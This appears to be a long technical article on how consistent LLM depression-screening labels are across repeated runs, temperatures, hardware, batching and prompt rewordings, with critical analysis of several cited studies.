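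The evidence for the trade-off between accuracy and consistency described in the paper's subtitle is mixed. Over the 25 runs, all three models had their highest average correlation with the experts at a temperature of 0.5 rather than zero, and the best result came from averaging 25 GPT-4 runs at a temperature of 1. In the two-run data, though, GPT-3.5 did best at zero on both tasks, while GPT-4's and Llama 3's results differed by no more than 0.03 between temperatures, which is too little to interpret with about 50 speakers. Llama 3 was also the most consistent model, and it was about as accurate as GPT-4 on one task and slightly more accurate on the other. Averaging probably explains most of the advantage of higher temperatures, since random errors partly cancel out over many runs, but a clinic that runs the model once doesn't get that benefit.

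Temperature isn't the only source of differences between repeated runs. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 11 models that scored essays at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. Sampling at 0.7 accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeats, depending on the model. It shifted the models' average strictness by at most 9 points on a 1,000-point scale. For those essays, a lower temperature mostly reduced the scatter in scores, and the shift in the PHQ-8 example above may be unusual.

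### A search for the best temperature

Lorenzoni and colleagues, in *GPT-4 on Clinic Depression Assessment*, looked for the temperature at which GPT-4 screened DAIC-WOZ interviews best. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the study shows that a single run per setting can easily mislead.

They began with three prompts at the default temperature. In the simplest, they asked GPT-4 whether the speaker was depressed. In another, they added four example interviews, two from each group. In the most detailed, they kept the examples and told GPT-4 to take the perspective of an expert in psychopathology. They then tried the detailed prompt at five temperatures.

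| Prompt | Temperature | Positive cases detected | Negative cases flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Default | 6 of 56 | 5 of 132 | 11% | 96% |
| With examples | Default | 42 of 54 | 42 of 129 | 78% | 67% |
| Detailed, with examples | Default | 30 of 54 | 32 of 128 | 56% | 75% |
| Detailed, with examples | 0.0 | 40 of 54 | 37 of 130 | 74% | 72% |
| Detailed, with examples | 0.1 | 43 of 54 | 38 of 130 | 80% | 71% |
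| Detailed, with examples | 0.2 | 44 of 54 | 42 of 130 | 81% | 68% |
| Detailed, with examples | 0.3 | 35 of 54 | 40 of 130 | 65% | 69% |
| Detailed, with examples | 0.5 | 39 of 54 | 43 of 130 | 72% | 67% |

The first three rows have almost the same accuracy, between 69% and 71%, even though the simple prompt flagged 11 people and the one with examples flagged 84. Labelling everyone negative would have been about as accurate. These prompts give the model different information, so we can learn little about run-to-run variation by comparing them.

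The paper concludes that GPT-4 performs best and most consistently at temperatures between 0.0 and 0.2, and that results become unpredictable from 0.3 upwards. But the team appears to have run each setting only once, which is enough to measure how accurate the labels were in that run but not how consistent they are across runs. A model could score well on one run and change many labels on the next, or it could repeat the same mistakes every time.

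The apparent decline in sensitivity also comes mostly from one run. GPT-4 detected 35 positive cases at a temperature of 0.3, compared with 40 at zero and 39 at 0.5. If every positive case had the same 74% chance of detection at any temperature, five runs would differ by at least this much about 29% of the time. That calculation probably overstates the role of chance, because some interviews are clear enough that their labels would rarely change. The sweep therefore can't rule out an effect of temperature or establish a best range. Several runs at each setting would have distinguished an effect of temperature from chance.

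Sensitivity was higher at all five temperatures in the sweep than in the earlier test of the detailed prompt at the default temperature. The two results aren't directly comparable, however, because Lorenzoni and colleagues had changed their software between the tests to fix a problem that had prevented it from processing some interviews. They report that results varied between runs with identical settings, and suggest averaging several runs in future.

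In *Large Language Model in Automatic Depression Detection*, Ling and Chorney (2026) tested models from five families, all with under 15 billion parameters. They ran each model ten times to label DAIC-WOZ transcripts as depressed or not depressed. The highest accuracy was 67.7%, from a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which is below the 69.8% that would result from labeling all 189 participants not depressed. The highest sensitivity was 92.9%, from the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.

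Ten repeats are enough to show how often each person's label flips, but the published abstract gives only overall performance. A model can average 67.7% by making the same mistakes on every run or different ones each time. A second run would help only if the mistakes differ, in which case it would expose many of the unreliable labels.

### Three runs on every transcript

The study by Loweimi and colleagues shows much more clearly how repeated scores vary. Three models, Phi-4, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, estimated HADS anxiety and depression scores for the 111 Scottish speakers. Each model was given four versions of every transcript, one typed by a person and three produced by large, medium and small versions of Whisper. The team ran every combination three times at a temperature of about 0.7, a typical default, to see how the models would behave in ordinary use. Each Whisper version produced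 one fixed transcript per speaker, so only the language model's sampling changed between runs.

Gemma was the most consistent, with ICCs from 0.947 to 0.964 across the four versions and both scales. Phi-4's ICCs ranged from 0.890 to 0.925. These are consistency ICCs for single runs, and averaging over several runs would raise them.

Llama was less consistent even on the typed transcripts, at 0.753 for anxiety and 0.818 for depression. On the small Whisper version's transcripts, which had the most errors, its ICCs fell to 0.358 and 0.381. (The paper's abstract describes a fall from 0.82 to 0.36, which combines the depression figure for typed transcripts with the anxiety figure for automatic ones.)

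An ICC doesn't say how many people would get a different label, but a rough conversion is possible. If scores follow a bell curve and half the people score above the cut-off,

flip rate ≈ arccos(ICC) / π

with the angle in radians. For Gemma and Phi-4 this gives a flip rate of 9% to 15%, even though their ICCs count as good or excellent on the scale that Loweimi and colleagues use. For Llama it gives about 20% on typed depression transcripts and 38% on the worst automatic ones. The real rates would probably be lower with the HADS cut-off of 11, because these speakers' own questionnaires averaged only 6.7 for anxiety and 5.0 for depression.

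It isn't clear why Llama became so unstable. Loweimi and colleagues suggest that transcription errors amplify the randomness in its output, but they did not test this. The ICC may have fallen partly because Llama gave different people more similar scores on these transcripts.

The team also tested whether any of the three runs gave systematically higher or lower scores than the others. For Llama on the worst transcripts, the differences were significant for both anxiety (p = 0.04) and depression (p = 0.03), which the team interpreted as a sign of something beyond random sampling. But the three runs used identical settings, so they should not differ systematically. The team made 24 such comparisons, and about one would be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so two weak results from the same set of runs could easily be a coincidence.

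### What happened when "erm" disappeared

Whisper's tendency to drop hesitations unexpectedly improved Phi-4's anxiety estimates. Their rank correlation with the questionnaires was 0.469 with the typed transcripts and 0.503 with those from the small Whisper version. Loweimi and colleagues think that Phi-4 had been treating "erm" as a sign of anxiety, when it was just part of how these mostly older speakers talked. Phi-4 cited "erm" more often than any other word to justify its anxiety scores, which supports that idea, though the prompt itself gives "erm" as an example of a hesitation to look for.

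The explanation fits the correlations only loosely. All three Whisper versions removed a similar share of words, between 4.1% and 4.6%, yet Phi-4's correlation fell to 0.430 with the large version and rose to 0.496 with the medium one. With 111 speakers, a rise from 0.469 to 0.503 may be due to chance.

Removing hesitations did not help the other models. When transcripts from the small version of Whisper replaced the typed ones, Gemma's correlation fell from 0.476 to 0.409 for anxiety and from 0.476 to 0.379 for depression. Llama's fell from 0.451 to 0.338 for anxiety and from 0.475 to 0.422 for depression. Phi-4's correlation for depression also fell slightly, from 0.564 to 0.511.

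All these correlations use the average of three runs, so a single run would probably give somewhat weaker ones, especially with Llama. When an automatic transcript replaced the typed one, Llama's averaged scores moved by 1.5 to 2.1 points, compared with 0.5 to 1.0 points for the other two models. Three runs are too few to average out Llama's unstable scores, so some of this change would have appeared even with the same transcript, and it is hard to tell how much came from the transcripts.

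### Similar scores, different evidence

At least 93% of the keywords that Phi-4 and Gemma listed to justify their scores appeared in the typed transcript. For Llama, only 77% did for anxiety and 81% for depression, because it often gave clinical descriptions instead of the speaker's own words. One such description, "lack of motivation", appears in the prompt as an example of a sign of depression.

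The keyword lists changed a good deal between runs. Gemma's were again the most consistent, but even its depression keywords had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.62 between runs, compared with 0.38 for Phi-4 and 0.21 for Llama. Two ten-word lists that share four words have a similarity of 0.25, so most of Llama's depression keywords changed from one run to the next.

The keywords that different models gave as evidence overlapped even less, with Jaccard similarities of 0.22 to 0.25 for anxiety and 0.07 to 0.17 for depression. Yet Phi-4's and Gemma's anxiety scores had a correlation of 0.87. Loweimi and colleagues conclude that models agree much more on their predictions than on the reasons for them. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because correlation and Jaccard similarity are on different scales, and two models can pick different words from the same complaint.

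Finding a keyword in the transcript also doesn't prove that the keyword affected the score. The prompt places the keywords after the scores, so the model may be generating keywords to support a score it has already produced. A clinician should therefore treat a keyword list from one run as places to check in the transcript.

More recent models can be much better at quoting accurately. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which had models support answers to clinical questions with exact quotations, GPT-5.4's verbatim rate stayed between 98.2% and 98.4% over three rounds, while GPT-4.1 mini's ranged from 35.3% to 39.0%.

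### Repeated runs of 2026 models

Advice to use a low temperature is no longer practical for some of the newest models. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 returned an error when *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) requested a temperature of zero. DeepSeek V4 Pro accepts the setting, but *EMPATH* (2026), a test of emotional-support chatbots, found that the model's reasoning mode ignores it, so conversations still differed on every run. Claude Opus 5.5 rejects any request to switch off its reasoning, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*.

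Most available studies that repeat prompts on recent models use tasks other than depression screening from interviews. The closest in format is *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, which ran each model three times on 60 cases, each with two options to choose from. GPT-5 gave the same answer every time in 57 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 54, or a pairwise disagreement of 3% and 7%, respectively. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never changed its answer in the 59 cases where all its answers were valid. Neither did Llama-3-8B, a much smaller and older model, so perfect repeatability does not show that a model is better.

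*Large language models for late-life depression* compared pairs of answers to 30 questions. Reviewers judged 90% of ChatGPT's pairs clinically consistent, 83% of Gemini's and 73% of those from Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. The recommended urgency of care differed seriously in one ChatGPT pair, two Gemini pairs and four Doubao pairs. The ranking is uncertain with only 30 questions, but *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found a similar spread using 150 questions about breathing problems. In that test, 94% of ChatGPT-5.5's pairs were consistent, 89% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 85% of Grok 4.1's.

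Overall scores can hide almost all of the variation between runs. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol five times on two sets of clinical questions, and the model's overall score had a standard deviation of at most 0.4 percentage points. But the model gave exactly the same set of answers all five times on only 30% to 75% of questions, depending on the question set and how it received the clinical information. Many questions had several correct answers, which made identical responses harder to produce than on a yes-or-no question. In *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), where two GPT-6 models played human users, pass rates were also stable, but two runs agreed on 74% to 92% of individual tasks. Some of the disagreements came from the other models, which talked with the simulated users and graded the results.

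How consistent numerical ratings of individuals are from run to run also depends heavily on the model. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had three models predict how 340 people had answered two survey questions, ten times each. The single-run ICCs were 0.60 and 0.77 for GPT-5.4 mini, but between 0.97 and 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. On average, this gap is wider than the one between Llama and Gemma on the typed Scottish transcripts.

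The least reassuring results come from real clinic conversations. In *Feasibility study on a noninvasive assessment of ALS patient emotional state*, Garbey, Lesport and colleagues (2026) recorded visits by people with ALS, a progressive disease that causes muscle weakness. They gave the transcripts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude twice, a few days apart, and asked each model to rate the patient's anxiety about breathing, mobility, nutrition and money from 0 to 3. They report that at least one of the four ratings changed by more than 2 points in 40% of ChatGPT's outputs, 80% of Gemini's and 20% of Claude's.

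These figures are surprisingly high, because on a scale of 0 to 3 only a change from one end to the other exceeds 2 points. Other parts of the paper describe scores from 1 to 4, so it is unclear exactly what the team counted. The comparison covers only the first group of 14 patients, and the paper doesn't name the model versions. The companies may have updated their models between the two runs, in which case some of the changes would come from the update rather than from random sampling.

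## Why labels can change at temperature zero

A temperature of zero removes the random draws, but the logits can still differ slightly between runs. Computing them involves adding many numbers, and a computer's total can depend on the order in which it adds them.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store these numbers in floating-point form, which rounds each one to a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits, and the logit for "positive" is the sum of 10.0 and four copies of 0.04. If the computer starts with 10.0, each addition gives 10.04, which rounds back to 10.0, so the total is 10.0. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.16 and then 10.16, which rounds to 10.2. If the logit for "negative" is 10.1, the first order produces a negative label and the second a positive one.

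Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps between two and three significant digits. Graphics processors (GPUs) often keep more digits while computing a sum, so real differences are usually much smaller than in this example.

The same additions in the same order always give the same total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which one matrix multiplication, run 1,000 times on a GPU, gave identical results every time. A label can change only if something changes the order of the additions.

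### What changes the order

When labels change at temperature zero, the usual cause is the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. Another common explanation is that a GPU's many cores finish at unpredictable times and the GPU adds their results in order of arrival, but Thinking Machines Lab points out that the operations models use to generate text don't normally work this way.

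*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request that requires adding four numbers. If the request is alone, the GPU splits the work between two cores and calculates (a + b) + (c + d). If three other requests arrive, there is enough work to give each core whole requests, so one core calculates ((a + b) + c) + d. The other requests change how the sum is rounded, even though their contents never enter it.

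Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the team made the GPU add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

A model's output at temperature zero can also depend on the hardware. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero on two types of GPU, with two or four GPUs and three batch sizes. For a small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on 30 competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, or nearly three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was only 1 point, although the model's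 text differed between set-ups on more than 90% of the problems. Most of those differences either did not change the final answer or cancelled out in the average. With 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven digits, the text differed on only 2.2% of the 500 problems.

Prefix caching can also change the output. The software saves intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt starts the same way, which is an obvious choice when asking the eight PHQ-8 questions about one transcript. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested caching on tasks that took about ten requests each, processing one request at a time. Without caching, repeated runs matched on every token. With Qwen2.5 7B, turning caching on changed the output in 37% of tasks with 16-bit weights and 83% with 4-bit weights.

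The program llama.cpp also keeps a separate store of earlier conversations by default. With the store on, 31 of 80 tasks changed between two runs, compared with one of 80 with it off. On a server with the store on, the text a model generates about one patient could depend on which patients' transcripts came before.

Many large models also contain separate sets of weights, or "experts", and use only the few that score highest for each token. If two experts are almost tied, a rounding difference can send the token through different weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that this routing can also depend on how busy the server is. Qwen3-235B uses experts, but its answers were identical once the order of addition was fixed, so routing added no randomness of its own in that test.

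### How one token redirects the reasoning

A rounding difference changes the chosen token only when the top candidates have nearly equal probabilities. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another set-up, the same model gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it chose "have" instead.

Once one token differs, the model predicts every later token from a different text. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, generated 512-token answers with Llama 3.1 8B, first one at a time and then in changing batches. The two versions typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch they had almost nothing in common.

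Long reasoning gives a model more chances to reach a near-tie. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, a one-token answer would almost never change, but 2,000 tokens of reasoning would have an 18% chance of at least one change. Many such changes would only affect the wording. But in the earlier example of a speaker who sleeps badly, one changed token could switch the explanation between low mood and a new baby, which could change the label.

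### The first systematic measurement

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured how often this happens. They gave five models eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ten times each, at temperature zero with a fixed seed. The table shows, for two of the sets, the share of questions on which a model chose the same answer all ten times. In one set, the model decides whether a list of directions leads back to the start, so there are two answers, as in screening. The other set is college maths, with four options per question.

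| Model | Directions | College maths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 96.4% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.0% | 22% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.4% | 25% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 84.8% | 7% |

GPT-4o was much more accurate than GPT-3.5 at college maths but changed its answers more often between runs. Output length is a likely reason, since Atil and colleagues found that longer outputs were less stable. GPT-3.5 repeated its text word for word on 76% of the maths questions, while GPT-4o did so on none.

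Accuracy in the paper's actual runs differed by up to 15 percentage points. Its headline gap of "up to 70%" between best and worst performance is the difference between two constructed scores, one using the best of ten answers to every question and the other using the worst.

All five models ran on servers that the team didn't control, so it could only guess why results varied between runs at temperature zero. When the team ran Llama 3 8B on its own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, the results repeated exactly.

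One test suggests that temperature zero stabilizes some models' labels much more than others'. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026), four models filled in the PHQ-8 questionnaire for invented patients. Setting the temperature to zero cut the rate at which severity bands changed between runs by 36 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini but by only 4 for GLM-4.7, and the smaller reduction could be chance. GLM-4.7 was the only model that reasoned before answering, which may explain the difference, but the test can't rule out other causes, such as a provider ignoring the temperature setting.

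### One decision in 500

The most direct evidence for depression screening comes from the 880-configuration study, in which Lin reran a sample of requests for total PHQ-8 scores with the prompts grouped into different batches. The scores shifted by a median of 0.003 points and at most 0.68, and one of 500 screening decisions changed.

Two features of the method help explain the low rate. The models did no reasoning, so no early token could lead them to a different rating. Lin also calculated each score as an expected value, which moves only slightly when the probabilities do. If Lin had used the most likely rating instead, a tiny change in the probabilities of two nearly tied ratings could have moved the score by a whole point or more. The result therefore doesn't show how often a reasoning model's labels would change.

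### The cost of identical output

Thinking Machines Lab's solution, batch-invariant inference, adds each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch, so the GPU can't switch to the fastest method for each batch. In the lab's test, 1,000 short answers from an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the improved deterministic version, or 62% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, a widely used program for running models, gained a deterministic mode in September 2025. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) estimates that mode's overhead at about 34%.

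The slowdown can be greater on busy servers. Gond and colleagues found that when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed deterministic output, SGLang's total speed fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second, because all 11 had to use the slower method. Zhao and colleagues measured speed losses of up to 74% with another program, vLLM.

Both teams propose faster methods. Gond and colleagues' system generates text at full speed, rechecks it in batches of a fixed shape, and goes back to the last matching token if it finds a difference. For more than half of requests, it never had to go back. Zhao and colleagues' system processes each prompt separately, then pads every batch to the same size with dummy entries. It handled 15% to 324% more text per second than batch-invariant inference, but it is inefficient when only a few requests are running.

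Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical output only when the hardware, software and number format stay the same. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a newer system, ReproFuse, designed to produce identical results on different types of GPU.

A clinic with its own computer may not need any of these systems. *Same Request, Different Answer* achieved exact repetition just by running one request at a time with caching turned off. That would be too slow for a company with millions of users, but a clinic with a few dozen transcripts a day could probably process them overnight.

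If two labels are almost tied, a deterministic system will give the same one every time, so nobody can tell from repeated runs that the other was nearly as likely.

### Changes that repeated runs can't reveal

Numerical noise varies from run to run, whereas a change to the model or its software persists across runs. Ten runs on the same afternoon could therefore all give the same label, and that label could still differ from last month's.

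One such change is compression, which stores each weight in fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16. This rounds the weights, so the compressed file is in effect a slightly different model. When Lin switched Qwen2.5 7B to a 4-bit file and a different inference library, about a fifth of its labels changed, roughly 100 times the rate in the batch check. The library alone can also affect results. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which changing only the inference software moved benchmark scores by as much as 16.6 points.

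A commercial service may change without the user knowing. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites research by Chen and colleagues, who found that the accuracy of nominally the same GPT-4 model changed over time. An openly available model can also perform differently between providers, perhaps because they compress it differently or insert the user's request into a different template. Some providers also add hidden instructions that include the current date. *Dating the Model* (2026) found that this date can affect the output, and that outputs repeated exactly when the date stayed the same.

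The model name in a request doesn't always identify the model that answers. OpenAI's *Changelog* states that requests for "gpt-5.6" go to a model named "gpt-5.6-sol", and a provider can later redirect such an alias to a different model. LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support* notes that Claude Opus 4.8 answers some cybersecurity and biology requests sent to Claude Fable 5. Depression interviews are unlikely to trigger that switch, but a clinic should still record which model the service reports using.

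Upgrading a model can also change its default settings. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.8 answers without reasoning unless the request enables it, while Claude Opus 5 reasons by default. A clinic that changed only the model's name in its software would also turn on reasoning.

### Temperature and seeds on commercial models

Claude Opus 5, like Opus 4.7, returns an error for any temperature other than the default. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models*, a user quotes a similar error from GPT-5 mini, which accepts only a temperature of 1.

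A user who gets an error at least knows that the setting had no effect. But OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other companies' models, ignores any temperature sent to Claude Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A researcher could request a temperature of zero, receive normal answers and report a setting that the model never used.

A seed is the starting number for the software's random draws. With the same seed, the software makes the same draws, but rounding can still change the probabilities, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. At temperature zero there are no draws, so a seed makes no difference. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports that across thousands of fixed-seed requests to OpenAI's models, the outputs still diverged occasionally, at a small number of token positions. One third-party reference, *openai chat completions*,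 lists seeds as unsupported on OpenAI's reasoning models up to GPT-5.2.

### What a clinic can hold fixed

| Part of the configuration | On the clinic's own hardware | Through a commercial interface |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and transcript | Yes | Yes, apart from any hidden instructions |
| Model version | Yes, by keeping the file | Usually, by requesting a specific version, until the provider retires it |
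| Compression and inference software | Yes | No |
| Type and number of GPUs | Yes, until the hardware needs replacing | No |
| Batch | Yes, by running one request at a time | No |
| Caching | Yes, by switching it off | Only where the provider offers controls |
| Temperature and seed | Yes | Only on some models |

Requesting a specific version protects a clinic from unannounced upgrades only until the provider shuts that version down. OpenAI plans to shut down the November 13, 2025 version of GPT-5.1 on April 1, 2027, less than 17 months later. A clinic that screens the same patients every year would have to change models between visits.

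## Paraphrases, instructions and answer options

A clinic can use the same prompt for years, but someone else writing a prompt for the same assessment would probably have worded it differently. Repeating one prompt can't show what another would have produced, so researchers change the prompt and keep everything else fixed. What they learn depends on the kind of change they make.

### Four kinds of change

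The fifth PHQ-8 question is about appetite. Suppose the original prompt includes the question "Over the last two weeks, how often has poor appetite or overeating bothered the speaker?" and the model must answer with a digit from 0 to 3.

| Kind of change | Example | Should the rating stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "How frequently has poor appetite or overeating troubled the speaker in the past two weeks?" | Yes |
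| Persona or framing | Add "You are an experienced psychiatrist" | Not necessarily |
| Assessment policy | Add "If nobody mentions a symptom, rate it 'not at all'" | Not if appetite never comes up |
| Answer format | Replace the digits 0 to 3 with the letters A to D | Yes |

Strictly defined, prompt sensitivity means that the answer changes when only the wording of the task changes, so only a paraphrase tests it.

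A change of policy alters the task. If a speaker sounds depressed but nobody mentions food, a model following the original prompt might reasonably infer a rating of 1 or 2. Under the new rule, the right answer is 0. A model that gave the same rating both times would look stable only because it had ignored an instruction. In Lin's study, adding such a rule changed 21% of labels, and many of those changes may be the result of models correctly following the prompt.

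The effect of a persona is harder to interpret. A psychiatrist might notice signs that a patient would never report, so a different rating could be appropriate, but the prompt doesn't specify how the assessment should differ. A new answer format shouldn't change the rating. If it does, the cause may be the model's bias toward certain symbols, which needs a separate test. Adding example interviews, as Lorenzoni and colleagues did with GPT-4, gives the model new information, so it isn't a paraphrase.

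*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies a stricter rule. It treats typos, line breaks and synonyms as minor edits, but a prompt with fully rewritten sentences as a new measuring instrument. That seems too strict for screening, where two clinics could easily ask for the same thing in different sentences. But it avoids the need to check whether longer rewrites still mean the same thing.

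### How a few words change a label

A model calculates its logits from every token in the prompt, so even replacing "how often" with "how frequently" changes them slightly. If the new wording shifts the difference d between two labels' logits by s, the earlier formula for a label's probability becomes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d + s)/T))

Suppose the logit for "positive" is 0.3 higher than the logit for the other label, and a paraphrase shifts the difference by −0.5. At temperature 1, the probability of "positive" falls from 57% to 45%. At temperature zero, every run switches from "positive" to the other label. If "positive" had led by 3, the same shift would only have lowered its probability from 95% to 92%, and the label at temperature zero would not have changed.

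If a paraphrase raises the expected rating on each of the eight PHQ-8 questions by 0.2, a total of 9.2 becomes 10.8, and the person screens positive at the standard cutoff of 10.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) offers some evidence that prompt changes affect close cases most. It tested two models as judges of other models' answers, running two versions of the judging prompt 20 times each on ten questions. Verdicts were generally less consistent with the second version, especially on questions that were already borderline. The paper describes the two prompts as equivalent, but the second also included step-by-step instructions, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

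### Letters and positions

Many models favour certain answer letters or positions regardless of the options' content. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, give an example from Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model. The question was what would be most useful at home during a power failure, and the right answer was flashlights and extra batteries. Khan and Misri rotated the four options so that each appeared once in every position. The uncompressed model chose the flashlights every time, but a version compressed to 4 bits always chose whatever was in position A, so it was right only once.

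The team chose this question because it shows the effect clearly, but such changes were common. The uncompressed 0.6-billion-parameter model changed its answer between two orderings of the options on 42% of questions, and the uncompressed 1.7-billion-parameter model did so on 28%. Compression to 4 bits raised these rates to 64% and 34%.

PHQ-8 answers have a natural order, so a clinic is unlikely to shuffle them, but it could letter them from lowest to highest or from highest to lowest. Suppose that, based on the transcript alone, the model would assign probabilities of 0.25, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 to the ratings 0 to 3, and that its preference for A doubles the probability of whichever rating is labelled A. After the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the expected ratings are:

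| Meaning of A | Expected rating | Total over eight such questions | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No letter preference | 1.40 | 11.2 | Positive |
| "Not at all" | 1.12 | 9.0 | Negative |
| "Nearly every day" | 1.67 | 13.3 | Positive |

A model's tendency to choose A lowers the total score when A means "not at all" and raises it when A means "nearly every day". Reversing the letters changed about a fifth of the labels in Lin's study.

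How often a model chooses each letter doesn't show how many answers depend on the order. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, prove this for questions whose options rotate through every position. If a model always picks the same option, its answers land once on each letter. Any unevenness must therefore come from questions on which its choice changes:

unevenness of all answers = share of questions that change × unevenness of the answers to those questions

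Unevenness here is the standard deviation of the letters' shares. Suppose one model changes its answer on 40% of four-option questions and chooses A for 40% of its answers to those questions. Another model changes its answer on only 20% but chooses A for 55% of its answers to those. Assume that B, C and D equally share the remaining answers to these questions, and that all four letters are equally common on the questions where the model doesn't change its answer. Both models then choose A 31% of the time overall and have the same unevenness, although one changes its answer twice as often.

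Ok and colleagues tested 41 open models on 12 sets of questions. More accurate models changed their answers less often (rank correlation −0.95). A given model mostly changed its answers on questions where its top two options had similar probabilities. When a question whose answer changed was compared with one whose answer didn't, the first had the smaller gap between those probabilities about 85% of the time.

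The direction of the bias also varies between models. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) had several models grade answers on a five-point rubric, with each score appearing equally often in every position. An unbiased model would have chosen each position about 20% of the time, but the models favoured different positions under the same prompts. If a clinic changes models, the bias could therefore shift its scores in the opposite direction.

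Strong models can be nearly immune on questions they find easy. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the answer options on 77 questions from a law school admission test. The shuffle changed whether the answer was right on one question for GPT-5, one for Gemini 2.5 Pro and two for Claude Opus 4. These models were right at least 96% of the time, which leaves little room for change. Every question on which a model changes its answer has at least one wrong answer, so with K options and accuracy A,

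share of questions that change ≤ K(1 − A)

On four-option questions, a model that is right 98% of the time across all rotations of the options can change its answer on at most 8% of questions. The same calculation sets no useful limit for PHQ-8 ratings, because GPT-4o matched participants' own ratings only 48.9% of the time in Teferra and colleagues' test. The LSAT result therefore can't show that strong models would ignore the order of answers when a transcript is ambiguous.

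### Reworded clinical cases

In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) measured how often models change their answers when a clinical case is reworded. They took 100 questions from MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam, and 100 from DiagnosisQA, each with five possible answers. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every question in ten ways, for example by expanding abbreviations, replacing clinical terms with everyday ones or reordering sentences. They told it not to change facts such as numbers, negations, timing, severity or doses. The answer options and their order stayed the same.

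Alkaeed and colleagues used three entailment models, which estimate whether one text logically implies another, to check that rewordings kept the original meaning. They chose this method because opposite statements can have similar embeddings. A rewording passed if at least two models gave an 85% or higher probability of entailment in each direction, from the original to the rewording and back.

Of the 2,000 rewordings, 1,776 passed. GPT-5.2, a medical version of Llama, and a clinician who could not see the models' verdicts then reviewed them. The models rejected 23, and the clinician reinstated eight of those on a second look. This left 1,761 rewordings, or about nine per question. Since only one clinician took part, the study can't show how often clinicians would disagree about whether two versions mean the same thing.

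The team tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, nine of them trained further on medical text. Like Lin, it read the probabilities of the permitted answers directly, so random sampling could not be mistaken for an effect of wording. The table shows results for five of the models, with DiagnosisQA first and MedQA second.

| Model | Rewordings that changed the answer | Questions that switched between right and wrong |
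|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% / 12% | 20% / 26% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11% / 7% | 30% / 18% |
| Qwen3 8B | 10% / 12% | 28% / 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 16% / 15% | 28% / 27% |
| BioMistral 7B | 14% / 14% | 34% / 28% |

Across all 16 models, between 7% and 17% of rewordings changed the answer. On 15% to 37% of questions, at least one rewording changed whether the answer was right. The second range is higher because each question had about nine rewordings, any of which could change the result.

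The changes were concentrated in certain questions. If every rewording had the same 12% chance of changing Llama 3.1 8B's answer on MedQA, the answers to about two-thirds of questions would have changed at least once, but only 26% switched between right and wrong. Part of that gap arises because the 26% excludes switches from one wrong answer to another. However, the rate of change also varied more than twice as much between questions as chance alone would produce. Some questions seem to be close calls for the model, while almost no rewording changes its answers to others.

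Rephrasing the question itself usually changed the most answers. Switching from clinical to everyday language also changed many, particularly on MedQA. Abbreviations and changes between active and passive sentences had less effect. Further medical training made no consistent difference. Qwen3 8B Biomedical had the lowest share of questions whose answers switched between right and wrong on DiagnosisQA, at 18%, but the highest on MedQA, at 37%.

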